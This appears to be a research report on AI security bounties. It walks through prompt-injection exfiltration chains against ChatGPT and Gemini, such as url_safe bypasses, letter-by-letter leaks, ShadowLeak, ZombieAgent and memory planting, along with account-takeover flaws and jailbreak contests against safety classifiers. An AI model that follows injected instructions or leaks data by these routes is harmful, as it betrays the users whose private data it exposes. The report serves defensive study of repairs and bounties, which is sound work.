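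OpenAI paid Parameter $5,000 for reporting the flaw. Willison (2026), in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, thought this "a bit cheap" for such a serious flaw, and OpenAI's new base reward of up to $30,000 for a critical flaw suggests that he had a point. The total may still rise, because Parameter reported the flaw on 18 October, so its payment must fall within the 30 days for which OpenAI promised to top up earlier rewards.

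Researchers have found script flaws in ChatGPT's shared conversations. BeyondMachines' *Vulnerability in ChatGPT allowed for malicious SVG* describes one that lasted until 30 March 2025 and let an attacker hide code in an image file. Imperva's *XSS Marks the Spot* describes another route, which used files attached to customised versions of ChatGPT. If a customised version was public, any user who knew the right identifiers could download its files. The researcher looked for a way to use such a file to deliver a script through a shared chat.

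The faulty part differed each time, but in every case a shared chat showed one person's content inside another person's signed-in session. OpenAI could reduce the risk by displaying shared chats on a separate web address where the reader is not signed in.

### From a help forum to OpenAI's own code

Three months before Parameter's report, another team, from the security firm Hacktron, reached OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts by uploading a picture to OpenAI's help forum. *Hacking OpenAI* (Jaiswal, Pedhapati and Maini, 2026) dates the break-in to 25 July 2026.

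The forum runs on Discourse, a widely used program. Discourse passed uploaded HEIC pictures to an image program that used a library called libheif. The library had a memory flaw that a specially made picture could exploit, which gave the researchers a way into the forum. People could log in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts, and a weakness in that sign-on system let the researchers get into employees' ChatGPT and Codex accounts. Codex was connected to OpenAI's internal code on GitHub.

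The researchers had an employee's Codex propose a change to OpenAI's main internal repository so they could prove their level of access without reading anything sensitive.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Von der Backport-Lücke zum OpenAI-Konto*, checked the public advisories and found that the library's memory flaw had been public since 19 May, along with a corrected version from its developers. But Discourse's standard package relied on Debian, a version of Linux that was still distributing older copies of the library, so the flaw could still be exploited 67 days later, when the researchers got in.

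OpenAI thanked the researchers, paid them $6,500 and said it had fixed the vulnerabilities, according to NDTV Profit's *Researchers Used Anthropic's Claude To Hack Into OpenAI*. The payment looks low for access to a leading AI developer's source code, but it may still have been decent pay, since the researchers said this part of their work took an AI agent a few days and a human a few hours.

Here, AI mainly helped the attackers. The team spent several sessions trying to get a working exploit from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and succeeded only after Claude Opus 5 was released. Their wider project, which also found flaws at Slack, Zoom and Meta, took two months and cost less than $3,000 in model fees. Hacktron sells AI-assisted security services, so it has reason to stress how cheap this was. But the break-in itself is hard to doubt, because OpenAI made a payment and confirmed the repairs.

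Cathedral's break-in at Anthropic a few months later also went through another company's software. In 2023, one of the first serious leaks from ChatGPT came from an open-source library that let some users see other users' chat data. Flaws in components such as a picture decoder or a keyboard for formulas can expose private chats even when the developer has tested its model thoroughly.

### A leak that may not have been one

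In ordinary software, a page that displays another customer's record is good evidence of a leak. With a chatbot, the record may be invented.

Uzonyi (2026), in *Cross-Tenant Context Isolation Failure in ChatGPT*, reports an apparent leak of other people's private information into his conversation. He writes that OpenAI first mishandled the case, then reopened it, rated it P1 and paid him $2,000. Bugcrowd lists the flaw as accepted and fixed. That suggests OpenAI found something real, but Uzonyi discusses how hard it is to tell a breach from a hallucination, and OpenAI had not approved his publishing the details. The case is much weaker evidence of an attack path than Parameter's case, because Parameter's researchers owned the accounts at both ends and could check that the stolen text was genuine.

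### Which steps were new?

The attacks mix new techniques with very old ones, often in a single chain.

| Attack | Steps specific to AI | Familiar steps | Known bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot | The model follows an e-mail; its wording evades an injection classifier | Evasion of a link filter | None |
| Saved instructions in ChatGPT | One model passes instructions to another, which saves them | A trusted link hides its destination | None |
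| Coding agents and a GitHub issue | The agent follows text written by a stranger | An automated process has access to valuable credentials | None |
| Branch names in Codex | None | Command injection and token theft | None |
| Shared links in ChatGPT | None that deceives the model | Missing sender check, HTML injection, overly broad script rules | $5,000 |
| OpenAI's help forum | None in the path, though an AI model helped to write the exploit | Memory flaw, late update, sign-on weakness | $6,500 |

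Both known bounties in the table went to attacks that combined familiar flaws. Aonan Guan's known bounties for hijacking coding agents were $500 or less. This fits the policies Piao and colleagues surveyed, which accepted unauthorised access to data more readily than prompt injection. There are too few payments to calculate a typical bounty for either kind of attack, and the harms were not equal.

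The old and new flaws are more similar than they look in the table. In both, a component with a lot of access followed instructions from someone who should not have been able to give them. MathLive acted on a message without checking which frame had sent it, and Copilot treated a sentence in a stranger's e-mail as if it came from the employee who had asked the question.

MathLive's flaw was easier to fix because a browser labels every message between frames with the sender's address, which the sender cannot fake. The developers could solve the problem by checking that address. A model, however, receives the question and the e-mail as one stream of text. Developers can mark where the e-mail begins and ends, but the model may still follow instructions inside it. They can more reliably limit what the model can do after it reads the e-mail, for example by removing its access to the web.

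### What the programme totals count

Infosecurity Magazine reported 409 rewarded vulnerabilities in OpenAI's security programme. Within days of the launch of the separate safety programme, the total had risen to 417, according to Quinn, with an average payment of $590.95 over the previous three months. heise's *OpenAI supplements bug bounty program with data security* gives nearly the same average but omits the three-month period, so it reads like an average for the whole programme. Because the average covers only those three months, multiplying it by 417 would not give OpenAI's total spending.

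Individual rewards also varied widely around the average. OpenAI was rewarding about seventeen reports a month at the time, or roughly fifty in three months. A single $5,000 reward would account for about $100 of the average, so most researchers probably received a few hundred dollars.

These figures do not separate flaws in a model from ordinary web flaws, and OpenAI has not published a breakdown. Its security programme takes reports of unauthorised access to features or data, including access through flaws that could occur on any website. The safety programme, which now covers hijacked agents, rewarded only two reports in its first few days.

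Google's first year of AI bounties is slightly more informative because the reports concerned AI products. Google paid an average of about $360 per submission, including those that earned nothing, and product teams acted on roughly 23 reports. Some of those reports may have described ordinary web flaws in an AI product.

Attack paths are even harder to count, because the number depends on how researchers group their findings. Parameter combined several faults into one report and received one reward. Tenable counted seven vulnerabilities and techniques, several of which worked as one chain. Rehberger's two dozen flaws were in different products but often followed the same pattern. A programme could pay for fifty reports in a year that together describe only three or four new ways to attack its products.

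The totals also omit flaws that researchers reported without being paid. In early 2023, two researchers found ways to take over ChatGPT accounts, and one of them could read full conversations. SecurityWeek reported that neither received a reward, because OpenAI did not yet have a bounty programme.

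## What have researchers found after a flaw was declared fixed?

Researchers have repeatedly extracted private data from an AI product after its maker had fixed a leak, sometimes on the same day. In most documented cases, the maker had blocked one way of sending the data out but left a similar one open. Clear cases of an old attack working again are much harder to find. The evidence comes mainly from the researchers' own accounts, and much of it from one person, Johann Rehberger.

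### Four kinds of later finding

Suppose the maker of Anna's assistant acts on Ben's report and stops her mail program from loading images from unknown addresses. Months later, someone steals private data through the assistant again.

If Ben's original e-mail works again, perhaps because an update dropped the new rule, the flaw is a regression. If the rule is still there but an attacker can get an image past it, or if nobody added the rule to the phone app, the fix is incomplete. In a variant, the attacker uses the same weakness where the rule doesn't apply. For example, the assistant might open the attacker's web address itself, so the mail program never loads an image. A new path doesn't depend on that weakness. For example, the assistant might copy the reset link into a calendar event the attacker can read.

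These terms overlap, because "incomplete fix" describes a repair and "variant" describes an attack. For example, a clickable link that leaks the reset link is a variant, and it also shows that blocking images was an incomplete fix. To give each case one label, this section sorts cases by whether the later attack got through a gap in the repair or went somewhere the repair did not apply.

Whether a repair is complete also depends on what counts as the weakness. It is more useful to define the weakness as what the firm tried to close, usually the route by which the data left, than as the model's tendency to follow a stranger's instructions. Nearly all these attacks start with a prompt injection, so under the second definition every repair so far would be incomplete, and the label "incomplete" would no longer separate good repairs from bad ones.

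### OpenAI's check on image addresses

In early April 2023, Rehberger reported to OpenAI that hidden instructions could make ChatGPT display an image whose web address contained the user's data. OpenAI had no bounty programme yet, and he found little interest in fixing the flaw. He reported the same flaw in Bing Chat to Microsoft, which in May stopped the chatbot from loading such images.

OpenAI made its first repair in December 2023. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, Rehberger had stolen a consenting volunteer's conversation in a live demonstration the day before. Before loading an image, ChatGPT now sent its address to an OpenAI server for a safety check named url_safe. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, found it a bit weird that OpenAI had not simply blocked images from other sites.

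The same morning, Rehberger found that the check still let some of his images through. He tried 36 addresses on his own website, one for each letter and digit, and nine loaded. Those nine were enough to send the word "hi" to his server, one letter per request.

An attacker with only nine of the 36 signals can still represent every letter and digit by using pairs of signals, since there are 81 pairs. In theory, the leak would be half as fast as with all 36. In practice, requests can arrive out of order, and a browser may not ask again for an image it has already loaded.

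The fix was also limited to ChatGPT's website. Each app had to run the check itself, and the iPhone app did not. Rehberger warned about this in December, but OpenAI's new macOS and Android apps had the same gap in 2024.

By then, ChatGPT's memory had made the gap more dangerous. In June 2024, Rehberger showed that a web page could plant an instruction in the macOS app's memory to send him everything the user typed in later chats, along with ChatGPT's answers. The app still sent the data in an image address, as in his report of April 2023. According to Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, OpenAI fixed the app in September 2024, nine months after it fixed the website.

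### Trusted sites that strangers can use

Another gap was that the check always approved certain well-known sites. Rehberger found that these included windows.net, where anyone can rent storage from Microsoft and read the log of incoming requests. He reported this and other bypasses to OpenAI in October 2024.

Tenable independently found a similar bypass. Its *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) describes how ChatGPT's url_safe check approved every link on bing.com, including the search-result links that forward the reader to other sites. An attacker cannot add stolen data to these links, so Tenable got Bing to list a separate page for each letter and had ChatGPT load the links in the order that spelled out the stolen text.

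Tenable reported the bypass by e-mail on 10 December 2024 and had asked for an update six times by 4 March 2025. OpenAI still had not fixed it when Tenable published its advisory. Tenable learned about Rehberger's overlapping work only after sending its own report.

Some of Rehberger's bypasses from October 2024 still worked when he returned to ChatGPT in the summer of 2025. According to Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*, he could now also steal parts of earlier conversations, because OpenAI had begun adding recent chats to the model's input. He asked OpenAI about a fix several times over a month, received no update, and published the method without the exact instructions.

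OpenAI strengthened the check around August 2025. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger says this stopped the attacks he had demonstrated. Tenable demonstrated its Bing leak with GPT-5, which was released that month, so at least that gap must have stayed open until then.

Google had made a similar mistake with Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini. Bard could load images only from Google's own sites, but Willison explains in *Hacking Google Bard* that anyone can run a small program on one of them, script.google.com. Researchers shared a document containing hidden instructions with a victim. Bard followed the instructions, and the researchers' program collected earlier content from the victim's chat. Google then said it had fixed the flaw. The attack on shared ChatGPT links in October 2026 also relied on a trusted site, YouTube.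 A list of trusted sites protects users only if none of the sites lets a stranger receive data or forward requests, and large sites tend to have many features that allow this.

### From ShadowLeak to ZombieAgent

The image check did not help when ChatGPT opened the attacker's web address itself. The security firm Radware demonstrated this with Deep Research, a mode in which ChatGPT reads sources and writes a report. In the test, the user had connected Deep Research to Gmail, and the attacker had sent the user an e-mail with hidden instructions.

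Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack that took repeated attempts to develop. The agent refused plain requests to send out personal data. When the researchers got it to open their web address, it sometimes left the data out. They then got it to encode the data first, so that the software sending the request received only a harmless-looking string. After that change, the attack worked every time in repeated tests.

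In ShadowLeak, the request came from OpenAI's servers rather than the user's browser, so neither the user nor an employer's security software could see it. OpenAI had limited the addresses that could be used for images, but Radware found no comparable limit on the addresses the agent could open. ShadowLeak was therefore a variant of the image leak, found by a new team about 18 months after OpenAI's first repair.

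Radware reported ShadowLeak through Bugcrowd on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling the researchers and marked it resolved on 3 September. Radware (2025) named Zvika Babo and Gabi Nakibly as the lead researchers.

On 26 September, 23 days after the notice, Babo reported a way around the fix. OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from changing web addresses, so it could no longer attach a name or a reset link to one. Radware's *ZombieAgent* explains that Babo instead supplied a ready-made address for every letter and digit. ChatGPT opened these unchanged, one after another, and the attacker could read the stolen text from the sequence. Babo used a separate set of addresses for each position to keep the characters in order. Ten characters take 360 addresses, which a program can generate quickly.

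Rehberger published the letter-by-letter method in December 2023, and Tenable reported its own version to OpenAI a year later. OpenAI could therefore have tested its August 2025 repair against a method that had been public for about 20 months. It may have done so and accepted such a slow leak, but its later repair suggests otherwise.

Babo also got around a rule meant to keep an attacker's instructions from persisting. Once ChatGPT had used a connected service such as Gmail, it could not use its memory in the same chat. But it could read its memory first and then open Gmail. A shared file could therefore plant an instruction in ChatGPT's memory to look up the attacker's e-mail before every answer.

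Bugcrowd reproduced ZombieAgent and passed it to OpenAI within four days. OpenAI fixed it on 16 December, 81 days after the report. Goodin (2026), in *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, expects this cycle of fixes and bypasses to continue indefinitely, as it has with flaws that let attackers insert database commands.

### Only addresses that are already public

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 2026) describes a stricter rule that does not rely on lists of trusted sites. ChatGPT may automatically open an address only if a separate crawler has already found that exact address on the public web. The crawler has no access to users' conversations, so its index should not include an address that contains Anna's reset link. If an address is not in the index, ChatGPT tries another site or asks the user for permission.

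OpenAI rejected a strict list of trusted sites partly because frequent warnings teach people to click through them without reading. The new rule can still produce warnings, so its success depends partly on how rarely ordinary users see them.

Rehberger considers the rule a significant improvement, but he thinks the letter-by-letter method can still work. The attacker needs 36 pages that the crawler has already found, and a larger blog probably has that many. With 1,000 pages, each request can carry three digits, so a ten-digit phone number leaks in four requests instead of ten.

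He suggests preventing the agent from opening the same address twice in one session. That would hinder an attacker who has only one address per letter, but not one who sets up enough public pages to use Babo's separate addresses for each position.

Very short secrets are even harder to protect. If the attacker only wants to know whether Anna's mailbox mentions a planned merger, the model can open one public page for yes and another for no. A single request reveals the answer, and both addresses are harmless in themselves. The new rule should make stealing a whole mailbox much harder, but it can't prevent every leak of this kind.

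Rehberger had not tested the new rule when he wrote about it. He also worried that some OpenAI developers might not know about the rule and build features without it, which is roughly what happened with the macOS app. OpenAI says the rule now also covers Deep Research and its browser, Atlas.

### A possible regression in Google AI Studio

The best candidate for a true regression is a leak in Google AI Studio, a website where developers try out Google's models. Rehberger had already reported that the site could leak data through images. When he tested it again in 2024, he sometimes succeeded with images written in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text. He then found it easier to have the model write the image in HTML.

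In his demonstration, an employee uploads a set of performance reviews, one of which contains hidden instructions. The model summarises the other reviews and sends the summaries to the attacker one by one. The images used to send them are transparent and one pixel in size, so the employee sees nothing unusual.

Embrace The Red's *Google AI Studio* calls this an apparent regression or bypass, but Rehberger adds that the HTML method may have worked all along. An incomplete fix seems more likely than a regression, because Google had not set a rule telling the browser which sites the page could load images from. The occasional success with Markdown may have been chance, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

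Willison wrote about the finding in *Google AI Studio data exfiltration demo* on 7 August 2024. Google's security team had not given Rehberger a date for a fix, so he contacted Logan Kilpatrick of Google on X. Within 24 hours, AI Studio was showing the HTML as text instead of loading the image. This fix looks more reliable than training the model to refuse, because it works whatever the model writes.

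An attack can also stop working even though the flaw hasn't been fixed. In July 2024, the text that Rehberger had used to plant memories in ChatGPT stopped working, two months before OpenAI fixed the macOS app. He got the attack working again with a different version. Someone who had retried only the old text might have concluded that OpenAI had fixed the flaw, and later mistaken the leak's return for a regression.

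To confirm a regression, a tester needs the original attack, proof that it failed after the repair, and enough later attempts to show that it works again. The firm can collect these most easily because it has the old reports and knows when it changed the model. None of the accounts discussed here includes all three, so regressions may be more common than the published cases suggest.

### New ways into Gemini

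Most flaws later found in Gemini have been in parts of the product that the Bard repair did not cover. In April 2025, Tenable reported that an attacker could use Gemini's browsing tool to send out a user's location and saved information. In this variant of the Bard leak, hidden instructions again made the model send private data to an outside server, but through the browsing tool instead of an image.

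Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* reports that Google first classed the flaw as an abuse risk, gave it a severity grade seven weeks later, and awarded a bounty on 12 June. Google was still working on a repair on 17 June. Tenable's *The Trifecta* describes two further flaws in the Gemini family. One was in the model that personalises searches, and the other let attackers plant instructions in logs that Gemini Cloud Assist, a tool for Google's cloud customers, would later read. Google has fixed all three flaws.

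In January 2026, the security firm Miggo published an attack that used calendar invitations. SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) explains that the attacker hid instructions in an invitation's description, which Gemini read when the user asked about their schedule. Gemini then wrote a summary of the user's private meetings into a new calendar event, according to SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini*. This was a new way to get data out compared with the Bard leak, which used a web address. However, the security firm SafeBreach had already used invitations against Gemini in 2025, so Miggo's attack is better described as a variant of that work.

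landh.tech's *We Hacked Google A.I. for $50,000* (2024) describes taking part in LLM bugSWAT, an event at which Google's bounty team challenged researchers to attack its AI features. landh.tech later returned to Google's products and found a new path in the sandbox where Gemini runs code. Because the sandbox is a different component, this finding doesn't show that any earlier repair had failed.

### Weaknesses that nobody had declared fixed

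Some repeated findings look like failed repairs but involve flaws that were never fixed. When Rehberger reported in May 2024 that a web page could write to ChatGPT's memory, OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue. A September 2024 fix stopped the macOS app from leaking data, but web pages could still plant memories. That weakness was still open in 2025, when Tenable and Radware both planted memories, even though OpenAI had added limits on how ChatGPT could combine memory with other features.

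In November 2025, PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* showed that a web page could make the browser agent in Google's Antigravity steal passwords and code. Google already listed leaks of this kind as known issues. In June 2026, *Faking the Pipeline* (Odson and Morris, 2026) described another leak, in which instructions hidden in a web page's title led Antigravity to read a developer's local settings and send them out through an image in the chat. This attack sent data out by a different route, and there is no sign that Google had claimed to have closed that route, so the second leak is not evidence of a failed fix.

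Prompt Armor's reuse of Rehberger's upload attack on Claude belongs here as well, since neither case involved a known repair that could have failed.

### The dated cases together

Each interval runs from the firm's repair to the later report, or to publication where the date of the report is not known.

| Repair | Later finding | Interval | Kind | Why the repair did not stop it | Finder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
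| ChatGPT image check, December 2023 | Letters sent through separate image addresses | Same day | Incomplete fix | The check approved some of the attacker's addresses | Same person |
| ChatGPT image check, December 2023 | Leak through the macOS app, June 2024 | 6 months | Incomplete fix | Each app needed its own check | Same person |
| ChatGPT image check, December 2023 | Leak through trusted storage, October 2024 | 10 months | Incomplete fix | Strangers could read logs on a trusted site | Same person |
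| ChatGPT image check, December 2023 | Leak through Bing links, December 2024 | Nearly 12 months | Incomplete fix | A trusted site forwarded the requests | Strangers |
| ChatGPT image check, December 2023 | ShadowLeak, June 2025 | 18 months | Variant | The agent opened addresses itself | Strangers |
| ShadowLeak repair, August 2025 | ZombieAgent, September 2025 | About 7 weeks | Incomplete fix | The model could still choose between finished addresses | Same person |
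| Google AI Studio, before August 2024 | Leak through HTML images, August 2024 | Unknown | Probably incomplete fix | The site still loaded images from anywhere | Same person |
| Bard image leak, 2023 | Leak through the browsing tool, April 2025 | Over a year | Variant | A different tool sent the data | Strangers |
| Bard image leak, 2023 | Calendar attack, January 2026 | About 2 years | New path | The data left in a calendar event | Strangers |

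The table can't show how often repairs fail, because researchers rarely write about repairs that held. Suppose firms make 100 repairs and ten of them fail. If researchers publish 80% of the failures but only 5% of the successes, about 64% of published cases will be failures, even though only 10% of repairs failed.

Rehberger did describe one repair that held. He found an image leak in Google Colab, a service for running code in shared notebooks. The leak was not yet very dangerous because the model did not read the notebook's contents, but he expected Google to change that and reported it anyway. Google fixed the leak without paying him. When the model later began to read notebooks, Rehberger reported on Embrace The Red that he could still inject instructions, but that the leak through images was closed. This is a good argument for reporting a weakness before a new feature makes it dangerous.

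The gaps in the image check existed from the first day, so a ten-month interval means that nobody had reported that gap for ten months, not that the repair worked for that long.

### Did it matter that the same person came back?

In five of the six incomplete or probably incomplete fixes in the table, the person who found the gap had also reported the earlier flaw. People who had not reported the earlier flaw found both variants and the new path through the calendar. This makes sense because someone whose attack has stopped working has a reason to study the fix, while others may not know there was one. But four of the five cases come from Rehberger and the other from Babo, so the table is better evidence about two persistent people than about returning researchers in general.

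Returning researchers' main advantage seems to have been speed. Rehberger noticed OpenAI's first repair within a day because he had just used the old attack, and he already had a server ready to receive the data. Babo knew which step of ShadowLeak the repair had blocked. Neither needed secret knowledge. The letter-by-letter method was public long before ZombieAgent, and Tenable found the Bing bypass without knowing about Rehberger's similar work. Other outsiders would probably have found some of these gaps eventually, if they could still test the product and report what they found.

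These cases are weaker evidence for paying bounties. Rehberger first reported to OpenAI before the company had a bounty programme, and Tenable e-mailed its Bing report. Radware used Bugcrowd but does not mention a payment in its accounts. Of the later findings in the table, only the leak through Gemini's browsing tool has a documented bounty.

These cases support a small change in procedure, in which a company asks the researcher who found a flaw to attack the repair before it declares the flaw resolved. OpenAI had fixed ShadowLeak by early August 2025 but told Radware only on 3 September. Babo reported his bypass 23 days after that notice. If he had worked at the same pace from early August, OpenAI could have known about the gap before it marked the flaw as resolved.

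## What have jailbreak bounties and public attack contests measured?

Most published bug reports describe attacks that worked, and outsiders rarely learn how many attempts failed. In jailbreak bounties and public attack contests, the organiser chooses the model and a list of forbidden questions or tasks in advance, and records what participants send. The organiser can therefore count failures as well as successes, and estimate how much work a success takes.

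Jailbreak bounties and public attack contests cover a narrow range of faults. Participants working through a list of forbidden questions would not have found the fault in ChatGPT's on-screen keyboard, for example. But most public bug bounty programmes exclude jailbreaks, so rounds with fixed questions are almost the only source of figures on jailbreaks.

### Ten questions and no winner

The bounty Anthropic announced in August 2024 tested two content-screening classifiers, one that read the user's prompts and another that read Claude's answers as Claude wrote them and could cut them off. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic received 800 applications, invited 405 people and gave them ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

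An answer counted if an automated grader judged that it had at least half as much relevant detail as the answers of a model without safeguards. A universal jailbreak had to get answers that met this standard for all ten questions. Anthropic paid up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the jailbreak got the model to answer, and let participants resubmit once after telling them which answers had passed.

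About 183 people took an active part, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. They submitted 113 reports over two months. No report answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. When the team required as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports.

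Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). They based this on usage logs and adjusted it using participants' own estimates, which may have been too high. Anthropic paid out $95,000, including almost $3,000 for answering surveys about working time. The rest comes to about $20 an hour on the central estimate, although participants without a qualifying report earned nothing for their attacks.

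The defence looks less impressive because it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, making it impractical to deploy to customers. Anthropic also did not count one report that at first seemed to be a universal jailbreak, because it traced the result to a software error that let through a short piece of text after the classifier had flagged an answer. Excluding the report is fair when judging the classifier, but a real attacker would still have obtained the text.

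However, the successful answers may have been less dangerous than their scores suggest. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful participants mainly exploited weaknesses in the grading, and they believe many high-scoring answers were much less useful than an unprotected model's.

Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, because a method that answers only some of the questions also reveals a gap. Sharma and colleagues defend the goal with a simple model, in which a non-expert needs help with every step of a long process and has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each one. For a ten-step process, the chance of getting detailed answers to every step is only about 0.6%. But the model treats the steps as independent, and someone trying to make a weapon could use a different jailbreak for each step. So Willison's objection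 seems right, even if a universal jailbreak is the worst case.

### Four winners in the last two days

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to get a demonstration version of the system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which has the same title as the paper, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chat interactions. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh.

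One of the four, the team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, used what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. Another entrant's method was borderline because it needed substantial changes for some questions. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, the other two combined several jailbreaks. Anthropic had offered $10,000 for the first full pass and $20,000 for the first universal one, and it added prizes for the other two entrants, for a total of $55,000.

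Anthropic announced the prizes on 5 February, two days after the contest began, so it is unclear whether the late successes came from practice, from the money or from people who joined because of it. The number of participants is also uncertain. A chart in Anthropic's post gives 339 as the number who passed the first question, so that figure may leave out everyone who failed it.

Anthropic argues that its demonstration was easier to beat than a real product. The automated grader quickly told entrants whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in practice it could investigate suspicious users and update the defence. Both points are reasonable, but a real attacker would have more than a week to keep trying.

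### How later versions did

In May 2025 Anthropic opened another closed round, with rewards of up to $25,000, to test an updated system on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) says the round began with researchers from the first programme and also took applications from new ones. On 22 May, participants moved on to the new Claude Opus 4.

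The announcement gave no result, but *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) later reported counts of "high-risk vulnerabilities" for four versions of the defence. The oldest version protected Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so its figures probably include the May round. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to at least six of eight questions with half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. This partly meets Willison's objection, since an attack no longer has to get every question answered to count.

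| Version | How it screened conversations | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | One classifier for prompts, another for answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | One classifier read each answer together with its prompt | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage | A cheap classifier sent about 10% of traffic to a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
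| Production | A probe of the model's internal activity sent about 5.5% to a stronger classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The exchange classifier was built to catch attacks that the earlier pair had missed because neither classifier saw the whole conversation. It needed about 50% more computing to run. The next two versions mainly reduced the computing required. The production version adds 3.5% as much computing as the last generation did, and it flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a month-long trial. Customers could therefore tolerate it, unlike the 2024 prototype.

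Attackers found about 19 high-risk vulnerabilities per million queries in the last generation and about five in the production version. The drop is encouraging, but the counts are small. If the two versions were equally hard to break, a result at least this favourable to the newer one would still occur about 15% of the time. The uncertainty is greater than this suggests, because thousands of queries may come from one person pursuing one idea.

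Anthropic changed the rules as well as the defence. For the two newest versions, it raised the maximum reward to $35,000, paid less for attacks that answered fewer questions, and replaced four of the eight questions. Lower payments for partial success may have discouraged some of the reports counted in the vulnerability rate. But Anthropic gave participants practice questions with their marking schemes, which should have made their attacks more effective. The published figures don't distinguish these effects from the improvement in the classifiers.

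Anthropic's programme is now permanent. Anthropic gives accepted participants free access to the classifiers on its most advanced model, sets questions about biological threats, and checks whether its monitoring detects their attacks. Participants need Anthropic's consent to publish a jailbreak, even after it has been fixed.

### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has run similar rounds since July 2025 but has published far less about them. Entrants must find one prompt that gets the model to answer every question on a fixed list, starting from a new chat.

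| Target | Announced | Questions | Top prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | 10 | $25,000 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 10 | $25,000 |
| GPT-5.5, in the Codex desktop app only | April 2026 | 5 | $25,000, later $50,000 |
| GPT-5.6 and later models | July 2026 | Not stated | $50,000 |

OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) opened the first round to people with experience in AI red teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk. Testing began on 29 July, and OpenAI (2025) offered a further $10,000 to the first team to answer all ten questions using several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) kept both prizes for the next round and added a requirement that the winning prompt not trigger the company's moderation system. OpenAI vets applicants, and its non-disclosure agreement covers their prompts, the model's answers and all findings.

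OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the list of questions from ten to five. All else being equal, this makes a full success much easier. A prompt with an independent 80% chance of working on each question would work on all ten about 11% of the time and on all five about 33% of the time. A win in 2026 would therefore not necessarily mean that OpenAI's safeguards had weakened, although the new questions may be harder.

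OpenAI also dropped the $10,000 prize for using several prompts, though it may still pay for partial success. This seems a step backwards, because someone who can get all the answers with three prompts is nearly as dangerous as someone who needs one.

On 9 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the GPT-5.5 round into a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward. GPT-5.5 remained in scope until 27 July, and only GPT-5.6 was in scope after that. OpenAI might have raised the reward because nobody had won, or because the reports were valuable.

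No results seem to be public for any of these rounds. In its announcements, OpenAI does not name a winner or give the number of entrants, attempts or hours. The UK AI Security Institute's pre-release testing of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, described earlier, is still better evidence on those safeguards, even though its testers had much more access than a bounty hunter.

### Attacking 22 models under the same rules

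Anthropic and OpenAI each test their own models with their own questions, so their results are of little use for comparing the two firms' safeguards. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, runs contests in which entrants attack many firms' models in the same settings.

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, Gray Swan held a public attack contest with the UK AI Security Institute and sponsors including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes 44 scenarios in which an agent had rules to follow and simulated tools. In one, the entrant tried to make a medical assistant disclose another patient's records. Entrants attacked 22 models, whose names Gray Swan hid. An automated judge decided whether an attack had worked, and entrants could appeal to human experts.

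In Gray Swan's contest, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly on every kind of violation tested. The prize pool was $171,800, or about $2.77 per successful attack. That is very low compared with a bug bounty, but Gray Swan was paying for many similar successes against simulated systems and did not ask participants to write up new flaws.

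The paper gives an overall success rate of 12.7%, which it calculates by dividing successes by user sessions. Because an entrant could make several attempts in one session, the success rate per attempt was lower, at about 3.4%. Either figure could appear in a headline, so comparing contests requires checking which kind of rate each one reports.

Indirect prompt injection succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent. When the goal was a forbidden action, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. These results support the decision by Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to pay for injections that harm another user while excluding most jailbreaks.

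Anthropic's Claude models resisted attacks best. OpenAI's o3 did worse than it might have because it was added late, possibly after entrants had perfected their methods. More capable models were not reliably safer. For example, GPT-4.5 was much larger than GPT-4o but not correspondingly more robust.

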